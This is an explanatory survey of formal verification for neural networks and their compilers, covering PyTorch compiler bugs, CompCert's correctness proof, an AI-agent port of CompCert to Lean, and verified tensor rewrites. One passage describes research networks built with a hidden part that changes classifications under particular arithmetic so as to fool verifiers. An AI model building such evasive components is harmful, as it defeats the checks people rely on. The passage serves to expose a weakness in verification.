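# Formal Verification of Machine-Learning Systems and of the Optimisations Applied to Them

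## Trained networks, the programs that run them, and ways to check both

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement on every input the requirement covers. In an early example from 1949, Alan Turing proved that a short program for the factorial function always stops and gives the right answer. He proved a small fact about each instruction, then combined these facts into a proof about the whole program. Albarghouthi (2021) observes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that proofs of programs still follow this pattern. Engineers now use such methods on hardware, security protocols and distributed software. Machine learning adds trained neural networks to this list, whose behaviour is learned from data rather than planned by a programmer. It also adds the compilers and hand-tuned routines that rework a network's arithmetic to make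 it run faster, since mistakes in them can change the network's answers.

### From weights to GPU kernels

PyTorch is a widely used software library for building and running neural networks. Its beginners' tutorial *Build the Neural Network* (2021) sets up a network simple enough to follow in full, which sorts small pictures of clothing into ten kinds. The network takes in each 28-by-28-pixel picture as a row of 784 numbers. Three layers turn these into 512 numbers, then another 512, then ten scores, one for each kind of clothing. The kind with the highest score is the network's prediction.

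A layer multiplies and adds. Each of its outputs, or neurons, has a weight for every incoming number and one constant of its own, the bias; the neuron sums the weighted inputs and adds the bias. For a whole layer this is z = Wx + b, where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights and b the list of biases. An activation function then acts on each result separately. The classifier uses the rectified linear unit after its first two layers:

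ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. Without some such bend between them the three layers would collapse into one, because a chain of weighted sums amounts to a single weighted sum. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, use a layer of two neurons as an illustration:

z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The input (2, 1) gives 3 and 1. The input (1, 2) gives 3 and −1 before the activation function, and so 3 and 0 after it.

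The clothing classifier works the same way, with 669,706 weights and biases. Training adjusts them until the scores fit a set of labelled examples. They then stay fixed, so the trained network is a mathematical function f from 784 numbers to ten. The learning can go wrong at this stage. For example, f may score a boot as a bag, or change its decision when a few pixels change.

A file of weights computes nothing until a programmer writes f as a tensor program, a program over multidimensional arrays of numbers that flattens the picture, multiplies by the first table, adds the biases, applies ReLU, and so on. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists common errors in this step, including wrong array shapes, padding conventions and mismatched preparation of the data. For example, if the training code scaled every pixel to lie between 0 and 1 but the program in the finished product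 passes in raw values from 0 to 255, the scores are nonsense even though the weights are right and no error message appears. Exporting the network to another format can introduce more errors. Many verification tools read ONNX, a common exchange format for networks, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the conversion to it as largely manual and unverified. The paper adds that the ONNX documentation covers convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence and without a proper mathematical definition.

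The tensor program then goes through a compiler. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how PyTorch's own compiler, torch.compile, works. A front end picks the PyTorch operations out of the running Python program and records them as a graph. A second component rewrites the graph and generates low-level code from it, in C++ for ordinary processors and in the Triton language for GPUs, the graphics chips on which most large networks run. Standard compilers turn that code into machine instructions. On a GPU, the result is a set of kernels, small programs that each run one operation or several fused together.

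Fusion is a rewrite that combines several operations into one kernel. *Why Is PyTorch Compile So Fast* (PyTorch, 2026) gives the example of multiplying two arrays entry by entry, adding a third, and applying an activation function. Run separately, these operations need three kernels, which together read five arrays from memory and write three. A single fused kernel reads three arrays, writes one, and keeps the intermediate values in the chip's fastest memory. The clothing classifier has eight operations after flattening: three matrix multiplications, three bias additions and two ReLUs. If the compiler fuses each bias addition and ReLU with the multiplication before it, three kernels remain, and the function is mathematically unchanged.

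Li and colleagues collected 116 confirmed bugs, from every step of compilation, in which torch.compile produced wrong outputs with no crash or warning. One model should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 over six calls but returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 because the compiler reused an outdated graph. In another case, the compiler put an array's new axis in the wrong place when breaking a large operation into smaller ones, but only if the caller had given the axis as a negative number. The largest group, 25 of the 116, concerned operations that overwrite an array in place, often while a second array shares the same memory. Of the 296 reports that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority between April 2024 and April 2025, 57 concerned wrong outputs from compiled models.

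The kernels add their own hazards. PyTorch's example kernel processes an array in blocks and uses a mask to skip any positions past the array's end. Without the mask, a kernel that adds biases to a layer's outputs for one picture in blocks of 128 would still be correct on a hidden layer's 512 outputs, because four blocks fit exactly. On the ten final scores, it would read and write 118 positions that belong to something else. A kernel also fixes the order in which the GPU adds numbers, and because computers round after each addition, a different order can give a slightly different sum.

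### Three separate questions

Someone who relies on the classifier therefore wants to know whether the learned function behaves as intended, whether the program computes that function, and whether the optimisation preserves what the program computes. Showing that one of these holds does not show that the others do.

A network can behave well as a mathematical function and still misbehave when a program runs it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) demonstrates this with networks built to contain a hidden part that responds to the precision or order of the machine's arithmetic and, in certain environments, changes the network's classifications. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in exact arithmetic and in 64-bit floating point, but 0 in 32-bit floating point, which cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. All the verifiers they tried were vulnerable, because each one analysed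 the mathematical function and not the program. An ordinary network is unlikely to contain anything so contrived, but inferring the program's behaviour from the function's still requires a further argument.

A program can faithfully run a useless network. Before any training, the PyTorch tutorial gives its classifier an image of random pixels and prints "Predicted class" with the number 1. That prediction is meaningless, though the arithmetic behind it may well be perfect.

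Preserving a program's meaning is an equally narrow guarantee. An optimiser that does this for every program will also do it for the one with wrongly scaled pixels, so the optimised version will be wrong in the same way as the original. The stale graph in the study by Li and colleagues is an example of the reverse, where the compiler introduced an error into a sound enough program.

Together, the three answers can establish that the optimised program meets the requirement. If f meets the requirement S, the program p satisfies p(x) = f(x) for every input x, and its optimised version p′ satisfies p′(x) = p(x) for every x, then p′ meets S. With rounding, these equalities usually hold only approximately, so f has to meet S with a margin, and someone has to show that the margin is large enough.

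### Testing against proof

Java's Math.abs function returns the absolute value of an integer. It does so for all but one of the 4,294,967,296 values a 32-bit integer can take, which range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. For the lowest value, it returns the same negative number. *add Math.absExact*, a change proposal from OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, calls this "surprising, but true". Error Prone, a bug-finding tool for Java, has a warning called *MathAbsoluteNegative* about using Math.abs to make random numbers positive, because the result will very rarely be negative.

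Now suppose the function must never return a negative number. A tester who tries a million random inputs has about one chance in 4,300 of hitting the one that fails, and would need about three billion tries for an even chance. Someone attempting a proof finds it immediately. If x is zero or more, the function returns x, which meets the requirement. If x is negative, the function returns −x, which must be positive. This fails for −2,147,483,648 because 2,147,483,648 is one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer, so the result wraps round to −2,147,483,648. Nobody can complete the proof without changing the function or excluding that input from the requirement.

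Testing can be more effective than this example suggests. An experienced tester would try the extreme values first and find the fault in a minute. A computer can also test all 4.3 billion inputs in a short time, and a test of every input is a proof. But testing every input is infeasible for the classifier. If each of its 784 pixels has 256 possible grey levels, the number of possible pictures has 1,889 digits.

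A proof can also miss a fault. A mathematician who treats Java's integers as unbounded can easily prove that the absolute value is never negative. The theorem is true, but it describes a function that no Java program runs. Szász and colleagues criticise network verifiers for the same reason.

### Specifications and the tools that check them

A specification is a precise statement of what a program or network must do, against which people prove or test it. For networks it mostly has two parts, a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs:

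for every x, if pre(x) holds, then post(f(x)) holds

For the two neurons above, one might require that z₁ + z₂ be at most 2 whenever x₁ and x₂ are both between 0 and 1. The proof has two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the sum is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. Otherwise, z₂ is 0 and the sum is x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing inputs one at a time could not do.

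How complete a specification can be depends on the question. If the question is whether a program computes f, then f is a full specification. If it is whether an optimisation is faithful, the specification is the unoptimised program, and the optimised version may behave only in ways the original allows, a property called semantic preservation. No full specification exists for the learned behaviour. Albarghouthi argues that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat correctly, which is why people train a network to do it. People can write only partial specifications, such as local robustness, the property that the decision stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given one. A "verified" classifier is therefore one that has been proved to have some such property, and it may still misclassify images, for example by labelling a boot as a bag.

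A network verifier tries to prove or refute a specification of one trained network, and returns true, false or unknown. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every property it checks. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Completeness takes more computing time, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that incomplete methods can therefore handle larger networks. A testing method that declares a network safe because a long search found no counterexamples is an unsound verifier.

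Much of this work uses two kinds of general-purpose tool. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides automatically whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. To check the requirement on the two neurons, a user asks the solver for values of x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 that make z₁ + z₂ greater than 2. The solver finds that none exist, which proves the requirement. If such values existed, it would return a pair as a counterexample. A proof assistant, such as Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, takes more work to use. People or AI systems write the proof, and a small proof kernel (unrelated to GPU kernels) checks every step. The extra work is worthwhile for statements that automatic search can't settle, such as a claim about every program a compiler could be given.

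Neither tool removes the need for trust. The trusted computing base of a proof is everything the proof does not cover but that must be right for it to hold of the real system. TorchLean, built by George and colleagues, defines networks inside Lean and gives each operation an exact meaning there. Its GPU kernels are outside the logic, so their agreement with the operations they implement must be tested or assumed. TorchLean records it as an assumption. The chip and its driver are also part of the trusted base, and so is the specification, because a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong requirement.

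### Kinds of evidence

A machine-checked proof of a whole compiler covers every program the compiler accepts. The best-known compiler with such a proof is CompCert, which compiles C. Researchers have begun to prove similar results about compilers for tensor programs, often one rewrite rule at a time. When a transformation changes the numerical results, as storing weights with fewer bits does, the proof must bound the error instead of showing equality. Automatic verifiers prove properties of a single network's learned behaviour, one specification at a time. Competitions between verifiers show which networks and properties they can handle within a time limit. Certificates guard against errors in the verifiers by recording a proof that a separate, simpler program can recheck. Guarantees based on samples hold with a stated probability and can be obtained for much larger networks. Tests and reports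 of failures in use reveal faults in complete systems, including parts that no proof has covered. GPU kernels written by language models have recently given researchers a chance to apply tests and proofs to the same code.

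## Machine-checked proof of a whole compiler

Engineers usually prove a program correct from its source code, but the processor runs the compiled code, so a compiler bug can make the program misbehave despite the proof. Makers of safety-critical software often respond by turning optimisations off and reviewing the generated assembly code by hand. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy considers this expensive and only a partial solution.

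Xavier Leroy and his collaborators at INRIA, a French research institute for computer science, built the C compiler CompCert to close the gap. They wrote it in the proof assistant Rocq, together with a proof that covers every program it compiles. The first version compiled a large subset of C to assembly code for the PowerPC, a processor popular in avionics. The proof was new, but Leroy describes the compilation techniques as textbook material from the early 1990s.

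### The theorem

A program's behaviour, for the purposes of the theorem, is what an outside observer could notice: the input and output operations it performs, and whether it finishes, runs forever or goes wrong. Going wrong means executing an operation to which C gives no meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. C programmers call this undefined behaviour. Write P ⇓ B if running the program P can produce the behaviour B. For a C program P and an assembly program A, the theorem is:

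if compile(P) = OK(A) and P never goes wrong, then for every B, A ⇓ B implies P ⇓ B

So if compilation succeeds, the assembly program does only what the C program allows.

The theorem allows the compiler to stop with an error message, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Only testing can show whether CompCert accepts the programs its users care about. The implication holds in only one direction, because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which to evaluate the parts of an expression. The assembly program may therefore have fewer behaviours than its source.

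The exemption for undefined behaviour gives the optimiser some freedom. For example, if P divides by zero and never uses the result, the compiler can delete the division, and A then runs normally where P would have gone wrong. The exemption also means that a C program that writes outside an array gets no guarantee.

Leroy proved the implication in the other direction, that A can do whatever a well-behaved P does. This is easier because the proof can follow the source program as it runs. It is also sufficient because the assembly language is deterministic. A has exactly one behaviour for given inputs, so if A can produce P's behaviour, it can produce no other.

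### One pass, step by step

A compiler works in passes, each of which makes one kind of change. Constant propagation carries the known values of variables forward to the places where the program uses them. Constant folding does arithmetic at compile time when all the numbers in it are known. CompCert does both in a single pass, which it calls constant propagation. Here is a small program before and after that pass:

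| Step | Original | After propagation | Known before the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 3 | x = 3 | nothing |
| 2 | y = x + 4 | y = 7 | x = 3 |
| 3 | n = read() | n = read() | x = 3, y = 7 |
| 4 | z = y × n | z = 7 × n | x = 3, y = 7 |
| 5 | print(z) | print(z) | x = 3, y = 7 |

The pass first analyses the program, marking each variable at each point as a particular constant or as unknown. Anything the program reads from outside or loads from memory is unknown. If the analysis doesn't settle within a fixed number of rounds, the compiler marks everything unknown and leaves the code unchanged. Otherwise, it rewrites the instructions using the constants it found.

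The proof is a simulation argument, which *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) sets out in detail. A state of the original program matches a state of the rewritten one if both are at the same step, have the same values in their variables and in memory, and every value agrees with the analysis. For example, a variable marked as 3 must hold 3, while one marked unknown can hold anything. The central lemma is that if two states match and the original program takes a step, the rewritten program can take a step with the same input or output, after which the states match again.

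In the example, step 1 stores 3 in x in both programs. At step 2 the original adds 4 to x. The states match, so x holds 3, and the original stores 7 in y. The rewritten program stores 7 directly. Both are now at step 3 with the same values, and y agrees with the analysis, so the states match again. Suppose both programs then read 5 into n. The analysis lists n as unknown, so 5 is consistent with it. At step 4 the original multiplies y by n, and because y must be 7, both programs get 35, which they print at step 5.

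Leroy's proof makes this argument for every kind of instruction instead of for five particular ones. For arithmetic, it has to show that the compiler calculates the same result as the running program would have. If the compiler calculated with unbounded integers, the proof would fail wherever 32-bit arithmetic wraps round. Once the lemma holds for every instruction, the proof must also show that the two programs start in matching states and that matching final states give the same exit code. The result for whole programs then follows by induction on the number of steps.

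Some passes change the number of steps a program takes. After propagation, nothing reads x or y, so a later pass replaces steps 1 and 2 with instructions that do nothing. Another pass, branch tunnelling, then skips those instructions. The program takes two steps before tunnelling and none after it.

A proof that always allowed the compiled program to take no step would be flawed, because a source program that loops forever silently could then match a compiled program that is stuck. Leroy therefore requires a measure that decreases every time the compiled program takes no step. For branch tunnelling, the measure is the number of idle instructions left to skip, which here goes from 2 to 1 to 0. It cannot decrease forever, so the compiled program must eventually take a step.

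The first version of CompCert had 14 passes and eight intermediate languages, each with a formal definition of what its programs do. The proofs for the passes are easy to combine, because if the output of one pass does only what its input allows, and the next pass has the same property, then so do the two together. Developers can therefore change one pass and redo only its proof, as long as the languages on either side stay the same. CompCert's online index lists the proofs pass by pass, with Stackingproof beside Stacking, for instance. But Leroy reports that many translations that do no optimisation, which compiler textbooks treat as obvious, were surprisingly hard to prove correct.

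### A proved checker for an unproved algorithm

Up to this point the compiled program can use any number of variables. The PowerPC has 32 registers for integers and 32 for floating-point numbers, so a pass called register allocation has to place each variable in a register or, if none is available, in slower memory. Two variables can share a register only if the program never needs both at once. In the example, n and z can share a register because the program does not use n after computing z.

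CompCert represents these conflicts as a graph, with an edge between any two variables that must be kept apart, and colours the graph so that neighbours get different colours. Each colour stands for a register or a place in memory. Finding a good colouring is a hard search problem, and CompCert uses a well-known heuristic for it. Proving the heuristic correct would have been difficult, so Leroy left it as ordinary unproved code.

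He proved a checker correct instead. It checks the finished colouring to confirm that variables joined by an edge have different places, that no variable occupies a register reserved for something else at that point, and that integers and floating-point numbers are in places of the right kind. If a check fails, compilation stops with an error. A bug in the heuristic can make CompCert reject a program or produce slow code, but it can't make it produce wrong code.

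The same construction works for any compiler, however unreliable:

compile′(P) = OK(A) if compile(P) = OK(A) and validate(P, A) = true, and Error otherwise

If someone has proved that validate returns true only when A preserves the meaning of P, then compile′ satisfies the compiler theorem. Checking each compilation in this way, instead of proving the compiler once, is called translation validation. No program can decide for every P and A whether A preserves the meaning of P, so a validator will sometimes reject correct output, but developers can retune the unproved code without changing the proof. Jean-Baptiste Tristan and Leroy used the method for two more advanced optimisations, one of which moves computations across loop boundaries. Leroy conjectures that the method would also be simpler than a direct proof for many other optimisations.

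The rest of the register allocation pass has a simulation proof like the one for constant propagation, but with a looser definition of matching. Leroy requires a variable's value to be in its assigned register only if the program will read the variable again before overwriting it, a condition he had never seen written out in the compiler literature. Requiring every variable's value to be in its register would be too strict, because after step 4 the register that n and z share holds z, and the value of n is gone.

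### The trusted base and the cost

Leroy lists what must still be trusted despite the proof: the formal definitions of C and PowerPC assembly, the parser, assembler and linker, the tools that turn the Rocq code into a running compiler, and Rocq itself. He worries least about Rocq, because its small proof kernel rechecks every proof. The language definitions are the most delicate, because no proof can show that they match the C standard and the actual chip. In the first version, the definition of the C subset took 1,100 lines, few enough for experts to review by hand. A correctness theorem for the parser is hard even to state, since the meaning of a program's text is normally defined through the syntax tree that the parser produces.

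The definitions also assume that memory is infinite, so a compiled program can run out of stack space without contradicting the theorem. Behaviour covers only input, output and termination, so the theorem does not bound the program's running time.

The first version took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. The compiler made up 14% of the lines, the language definitions 10%, and the proof the remaining 76%. On a small set of test programs, the code it produced ran 12% slower than code from GCC, a standard C compiler, at its second optimisation level.

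The performance gap remains. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* describes CompCert as attractive for avionics, partly because it lacks the optimiser bugs that random testing usually finds in compilers. But it also reports that seL4, an operating-system kernel with its own formal proof, ran too slowly when compiled with CompCert.

The paper, published in 2021, therefore treats better optimisation as important for wider use.

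CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of the functional language ML, has a smaller trusted base than CompCert in one respect. CompCert compiles C but is written in Rocq, so it can't compile itself, and its developers need a separate, unproved compiler to turn it into a program that runs. CakeML is written in a language that it can compile, so its developers ran it on its own source code inside the proof assistant HOL4. This produced machine code for the compiler and a theorem that the code implements the compiler they had proved correct.

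### Moving the proof to Lean

*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a port of CompCert from Rocq to Lean, a language the team chose partly because AI systems have become good at writing proofs in it. CompCert had grown by then, and the part they ported contained 149,038 lines. The compiler now produces code for x86-64 processors. One expert directed many AI coding agents in parallel, which ran first on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and later on GPT-6 Astra. In about six weeks, the agents proved all 4,908 theorems and other proof obligations on the project's list, including the theorem for the whole compiler. By the team's own count, only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction, and an agent corrected one of those three.

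The agents' six weeks cannot be compared directly with Leroy's three person-years, because Leroy had to invent the definitions and find the proofs. The agents had a finished version to follow, although it was for a much larger compiler.

The team then tested whether agents could improve the compiler more easily in Lean than in Rocq. They gave GPT-6 Astra 24 active hours with each version and asked it to make compiled programs faster while keeping the correctness theorem. On 29 small test programs, code from the improved Lean compiler took 11.7% less time than code from the original CompCert, compared with 2.3% less for the improved Rocq compiler. The model added three new optimisations with proofs in Lean, including loop unrolling, whereas in Rocq it adjusted existing heuristics and added no new optimisations.

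This is weak evidence that Lean itself made the difference. Wang and colleagues ran one campaign per model in each environment, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the proof tools from the effects of the model's abilities, the code's layout or the model's choices while searching. The Lean campaign also started from a compiler whose output was already slightly faster than the original's, and a few test programs had different inputs in the two campaigns. The improved Lean compiler took about twice as long as the original to compile a program. Still, in both environments an AI agent changed an optimising compiler and kept its proof intact.

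### Proofs of the wrong statement

The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements first and left most of the proofs for later. Other agents then compared the translations with the Rocq originals. Their first audit found 1,091 statements reduced to "True", a proposition that holds trivially. Suppose a theorem should state that writing to one block of memory leaves the others unchanged. If its translation is "True", Lean will correctly accept a one-word proof that shows nothing about memory.

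Earlier builds had missed the problem because the file meant to build the whole project imported none of the translated modules, so the build checked almost nothing. A working build would not have helped much, because "True" is a valid statement in Lean. Finding the error required comparing the translation with the original. The team went on to complete eleven broad rounds of review. Review and repair used about 59% of the recorded tokens (units of text) that the project's models processed.

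Some mistakes did surface during the proofs. One faulty definition converted 1.0 from single to double precision incorrectly, so that converting the result to an integer gave 0. This made four theorems about such conversions false. The agents could not prove them and proved their negations instead, which led to the repair. Trying to prove a statement that is too strong will often reveal the error in this way, but trying to prove one that is too weak will not, because it is easier to prove than the correct statement.

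A weak statement in the middle of the development does limited harm, since later proofs that depend on it will fail. Mistakes in the final theorem or in the definitions of C and assembly are a more serious risk. For example, if the Lean definition of C wrongly treated many ordinary programs as undefined, the theorem would not cover them. The theorem would still be true and Lean would still accept its proof, but it would guarantee much less.

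No theorem connects the Lean definitions to the Rocq ones, but Wang and colleagues tested the port extensively. For all 18,807 programs they could compare with optimisation on, the Lean and Rocq compilers produced identical intermediate code at each of nine stages. This is strong evidence that the agents copied those passes faithfully. It does little to check the definition of C, and the team points out that a rule making too many programs undefined would not have changed any test result. They rely on audits to check the definition. In the final round of one series of audits, 25 of the 166 units lacked an accepted result, and the expert waived some of the planned final checks.

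### A neural network as source code

Suppose a programmer writes the clothing classifier in C, stores its 669,706 weights and biases in arrays, and compiles it with CompCert. The weights and biases are then part of the source program. CompCert's back end represents a program as functions and global variables with initial values. Its passes rewrite the functions and copy the initial values unchanged. If the C code has no undefined behaviour, the theorem guarantees that the assembly program gives the same output as the C program for every picture.

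Leroy expresses the purpose of a verified compiler as an implication: if the source program meets its specification, so does the compiled program. Someone has to establish separately that the source program meets its specification. For flight-control software, engineers can try to do so with tools for proving properties of C programs. For the classifier, they would have to prove something about what the weights compute. The compiler's theorem is the same for trained weights as for random ones, so it does not guarantee that the output is any good, and if the network classifies a boot as a bag, the compiled program will too.

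A compiler proof still lets a robustness result carry over from C to assembly. If someone proves that the C program, including its rounding, is locally robust around a given picture, the assembly program has the same property without further work. This depends on CompCert preserving floating-point results exactly. For example, CompCert normally avoids the PowerPC instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding because, as Leroy explains, the result can differ from that of a separate multiplication and addition. Compilers for neural networks get much of their speed from changes that alter rounding in this way, which a theorem of exact preservation rules out.

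## Proofs about compilers for tensor programs

A tensor compiler receives a neural network as a computation graph, whose nodes are operations such as matrix multiplication and whose edges are the arrays that pass between them. XLA, a compiler that works with TensorFlow, JAX and PyTorch, and TorchInductor, the component of torch.compile that rewrites graphs, both replace pieces of this graph with faster ones before generating code. The compiler then decides which of the remaining operations to fuse, in what order to run the loops and where to keep the results in memory.

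Each replacement follows a rewrite rule. Here is a valid one:

(AB)ᵀ = BᵀAᵀ

The transpose Aᵀ of a matrix A has the rows of A as its columns. The rule (AB)ᵀ = BᵀAᵀ holds for all matrices whose product AB exists. The entry in row i and column j of (AB)ᵀ is the entry in row j and column i of AB, which is the sum of A[j,k] × B[k,i] over all k. The entry in the same position of BᵀAᵀ is the sum of B[k,i] × A[j,k] over all k, which is equal because only the order of the factors differs. A compiler can use the rule to turn (AᵀBᵀ)ᵀ into BA, which saves three transpositions.

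The following rule is invalid:

ReLU(a + b) = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)

The rule ReLU(a + b) = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) resembles W(a + b) = Wa + Wb, which is valid for any table of weights W. But if a = 1 and b = −1, the left side is ReLU(0) = 0 and the right side is 1 + 0 = 1. The rule does hold when neither a nor b is negative, a condition called its precondition, so a compiler could safely apply it to the outputs of earlier ReLUs.

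Whenever XLA compiles a program, it runs a pass called the algebraic simplifier, which has 175 rules, 61 of them with preconditions. As Arora, Lu and colleagues explain in *TensorRight* (2025), nobody had verified these rules. XLA's developers relied on unit tests and often kept rules narrower than necessary to avoid introducing bugs.

Unlike CompCert, tensor compilers often change the rounding, so most proofs about them treat the numbers as exact reals.

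### Proving the rewrites in advance

*Verified Tensor-Program Optimization Via High-Level Scheduling Rewrites* (Liu, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) presents ATL (A Tensor Language), a small language inside the proof assistant Rocq. ATL programs are mathematical expressions, and its rewrite rules are theorems that two expressions are equal. A programmer optimises a program by choosing rules one at a time. Rocq applies each rule and extends a proof that the current program equals the original. Anyone can add a rule but has to prove it first, so a new rule cannot make the optimiser unsound.

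One of their examples adds each number in a list to the number before it, treating the number before the first as 0, so 3, 1, 4 becomes 3, 4, 5. The plain version copies the whole input into a buffer and then runs a second loop over the buffer. In ten steps, the programmer turns this into a version that works through the list in blocks of eight, with a buffer of only eight numbers, which makes better use of fast memory. For ten numbers, the new version needs two blocks, or 16 positions. It fills the last six with zeros, which a truncation operator then drops.

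On a small set of examples, C code from ATL ran about as fast as code from Halide, a language that Adobe uses for parts of Photoshop. Halide programmers also choose their optimisations by hand, but without a proof. ATL could express some optimisations that Halide can't, including im2col, which is common in machine learning and rearranges an image so that a convolution becomes a matrix multiplication.

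The 2022 proofs covered the rewrites but not the translation from ATL to C. In *A Verified Compiler for a Functional Tensor Language* (2024), Liu, Bernstein and colleagues proved the translation correct too. While doing so, they discovered that their published algorithm handled the truncation operator unsoundly. They fixed it with a type system that states the safety conditions the original algorithm left implicit, and the correctness theorem covers every program that passes the type check.

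Liu's MIT doctoral thesis, *A Verified Approach to High-Performance Tensor-Program Optimization* (2026), extends the work to the way GPU programs arrange arrays in memory. A layout is a function from an entry's coordinates to its position in memory. For example, take an array of two rows and three columns, counting from zero. If a program stores it row by row, entry (i, j) is at position 3i + j. If the program stores it column by column, the entry is at position i + 2j. Entry (1, 0) is then at position 3 in the first layout and position 1 in the second, so a kernel that writes with one layout and reads with the other will scramble the data. GPU programmers use the CuTe library to build complicated layouts from simple ones. Liu defines CuTe's layouts formally and proves properties of the operations that combine them. The thesis also derives programs for sparse arrays, which usually store only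 the nonzero entries, from programs for ordinary arrays.

These proofs apply to any program in ATL, but they don't cover the compilers for PyTorch or JAX, in which most networks are written. The 2022 definition of ATL also treats numbers as reals, while the generated C code uses floating point. That version left vector instructions and parallel threads to the ordinary C compiler.

### Proving the rules of an existing compiler

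Arora and colleagues, including several Google engineers, tried to prove that the rules XLA already uses are correct. In their system, TensorRight, a user writes a rule in a small language modelled on XLA's operations, and an SMT solver tries to prove it.

XLA's rules are difficult to verify because most of them should work for tensors of any size and rank. A tensor's rank is its number of axes, so a list has rank 1 and a matrix has rank 2. An SMT solver can handle arbitrary sizes by treating a tensor as an unknown function from positions to values and each length as an unknown integer. But it can't check infinitely many ranks one by one, and a rule that holds at one rank may fail at another.

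Arora and colleagues give an example of a rewrite rule that is correct for lists but wrong for matrices. One side of the rule keeps the first half of each axis, and the other keeps every second entry along each axis. Both then write zero wherever all the indices, counted from zero, are at least 1. On the list a, b, c, d, the first side keeps a, b and the second keeps a, c, and zeroing turns both into a, 0. On a four-by-four matrix, each side keeps a two-by-two square, but zeroing affects only its bottom right corner. The top right corner still holds the entry from column 1 on one side and from column 2 on the other, so the results can differ, which a check on lists alone would miss.

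TensorRight solves the problem by calculating a bound on the ranks it needs to check. An example is the rule that merges two paddings, which says that adding l₁ zeros and then l₂ zeros at the start of every axis is the same as adding l₁ + l₂ at once. The value at a position in the result depends on whether its index is at least l₂ on every axis and whether it is at least l₁ + l₂ on every axis.

Suppose the two sides of the rule disagreed at some position in a tensor of rank 3. Deleting one axis would give a smaller counterexample, provided that each of the rule's two conditions kept its truth value. A condition is true only if it holds on every axis, so deleting an axis changes its truth value only when that is the one axis where it fails. Each condition therefore prevents the deletion of at most one axis, which leaves at least one of the three that can be deleted. The same argument reduces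 a counterexample of any higher rank to rank 2, one axis at a time. If the rule holds for ranks 1 and 2, it therefore holds for every rank.

Rules that read a tensor in more than one place need a further check. If two of those places hold different values, deleting an axis must not merge them into one. Each pair of places rules out at most one more axis. For a rule with m conditions that reads a tensor in n distinct places, it is therefore enough to check ranks up to

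m + n(n − 1)/2

or rank 1 if this is zero. With several tensors, the last term is added up over all of them. Some rules treat groups of axes differently, as matrix multiplication does with the axis it sums over. TensorRight then calculates a bound for each group and checks every combination of ranks within the bounds.

TensorRight could express 121 of XLA's 175 rules and prove 115 of them for tensors of any rank and size. It proved 108 of these in less than a second, and 110 needed only one case. Of two earlier tools, TASO could express 14 of the rules and check 6, while PET could express 18 and check 16, but both checked them only for tensors of fixed size. Of the 60 rules TensorRight did not prove, 29 depend on how an array is laid out in memory, including those that reshape an array, and its language cannot express them. TensorRight also proved only one of ten rules with functions such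 as exponentials and logarithms, which SMT solvers handle badly.

Some of the proofs are only partly automatic. Of the 115 rules, 17 involve sums of unknown length, where TensorRight has to show that both sides add up the same numbers. The user supplies a hint about how to pair the numbers for 13 of these rules, and has to finish that part of the argument by hand for the other four.

TensorRight can also help make rules more general. One XLA rule removes a separate step that pads an image with zeros before a convolution, since the convolution can do its own padding. The rule excludes padding steps that insert zeros between the pixels because, according to a comment in the code, the developers chose not to think that case through. That case is difficult because a convolution can also spread out its input. If it places the pixels two positions apart, one zero of edge padding takes up two positions,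 so the combined padding must grow by two instead of one. Arora and colleagues worked out the general formulas and used TensorRight to prove them correct without the old restriction.

These proofs are about the rules as the team transcribed them, so they can hold even if the C++ code in XLA tests a precondition wrongly.

### Checking one compilation at a time

Translation validation, which CompCert uses for a few passes, can also catch mistakes in the code that applies a rule. Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced it in 1998 for compilers that produce C from synchronous languages, which engineers use to program embedded controllers.

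Alive2, which Nuno Lopes and colleagues published in 2021, applies the method to LLVM, a compiler framework that XLA and Triton use to produce machine code. Alive2 takes a function before and after an optimisation and uses an SMT solver to search for an input on which the new version behaves in a way the old version does not allow. Running it on LLVM's test suite exposed 47 new bugs. To keep the problem manageable, Alive2 unrolls loops only a limited number of times, so it can miss an error that first appears in a later iteration.

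Neural networks are hard to validate because they contain so much floating-point arithmetic, which SMT solvers are slow to reason about exactly. In 2022, Bang and colleagues built a validator for MLIR, a framework on which many machine-learning compilers are based. It treats floating-point operations as unknown functions with a few known properties. For example, if a compiler changes xw + b to b + wx, the validator can prove the two expressions equal by assuming only that addition and multiplication are commutative, which is also true of rounded arithmetic. If two versions don't match, the validator can describe the operations more precisely and try again. Bang and colleagues split the programs into smaller parts and validated high-level transformations of a text classifier and two compact image classifiers, SqueezeNet and MobileNet.

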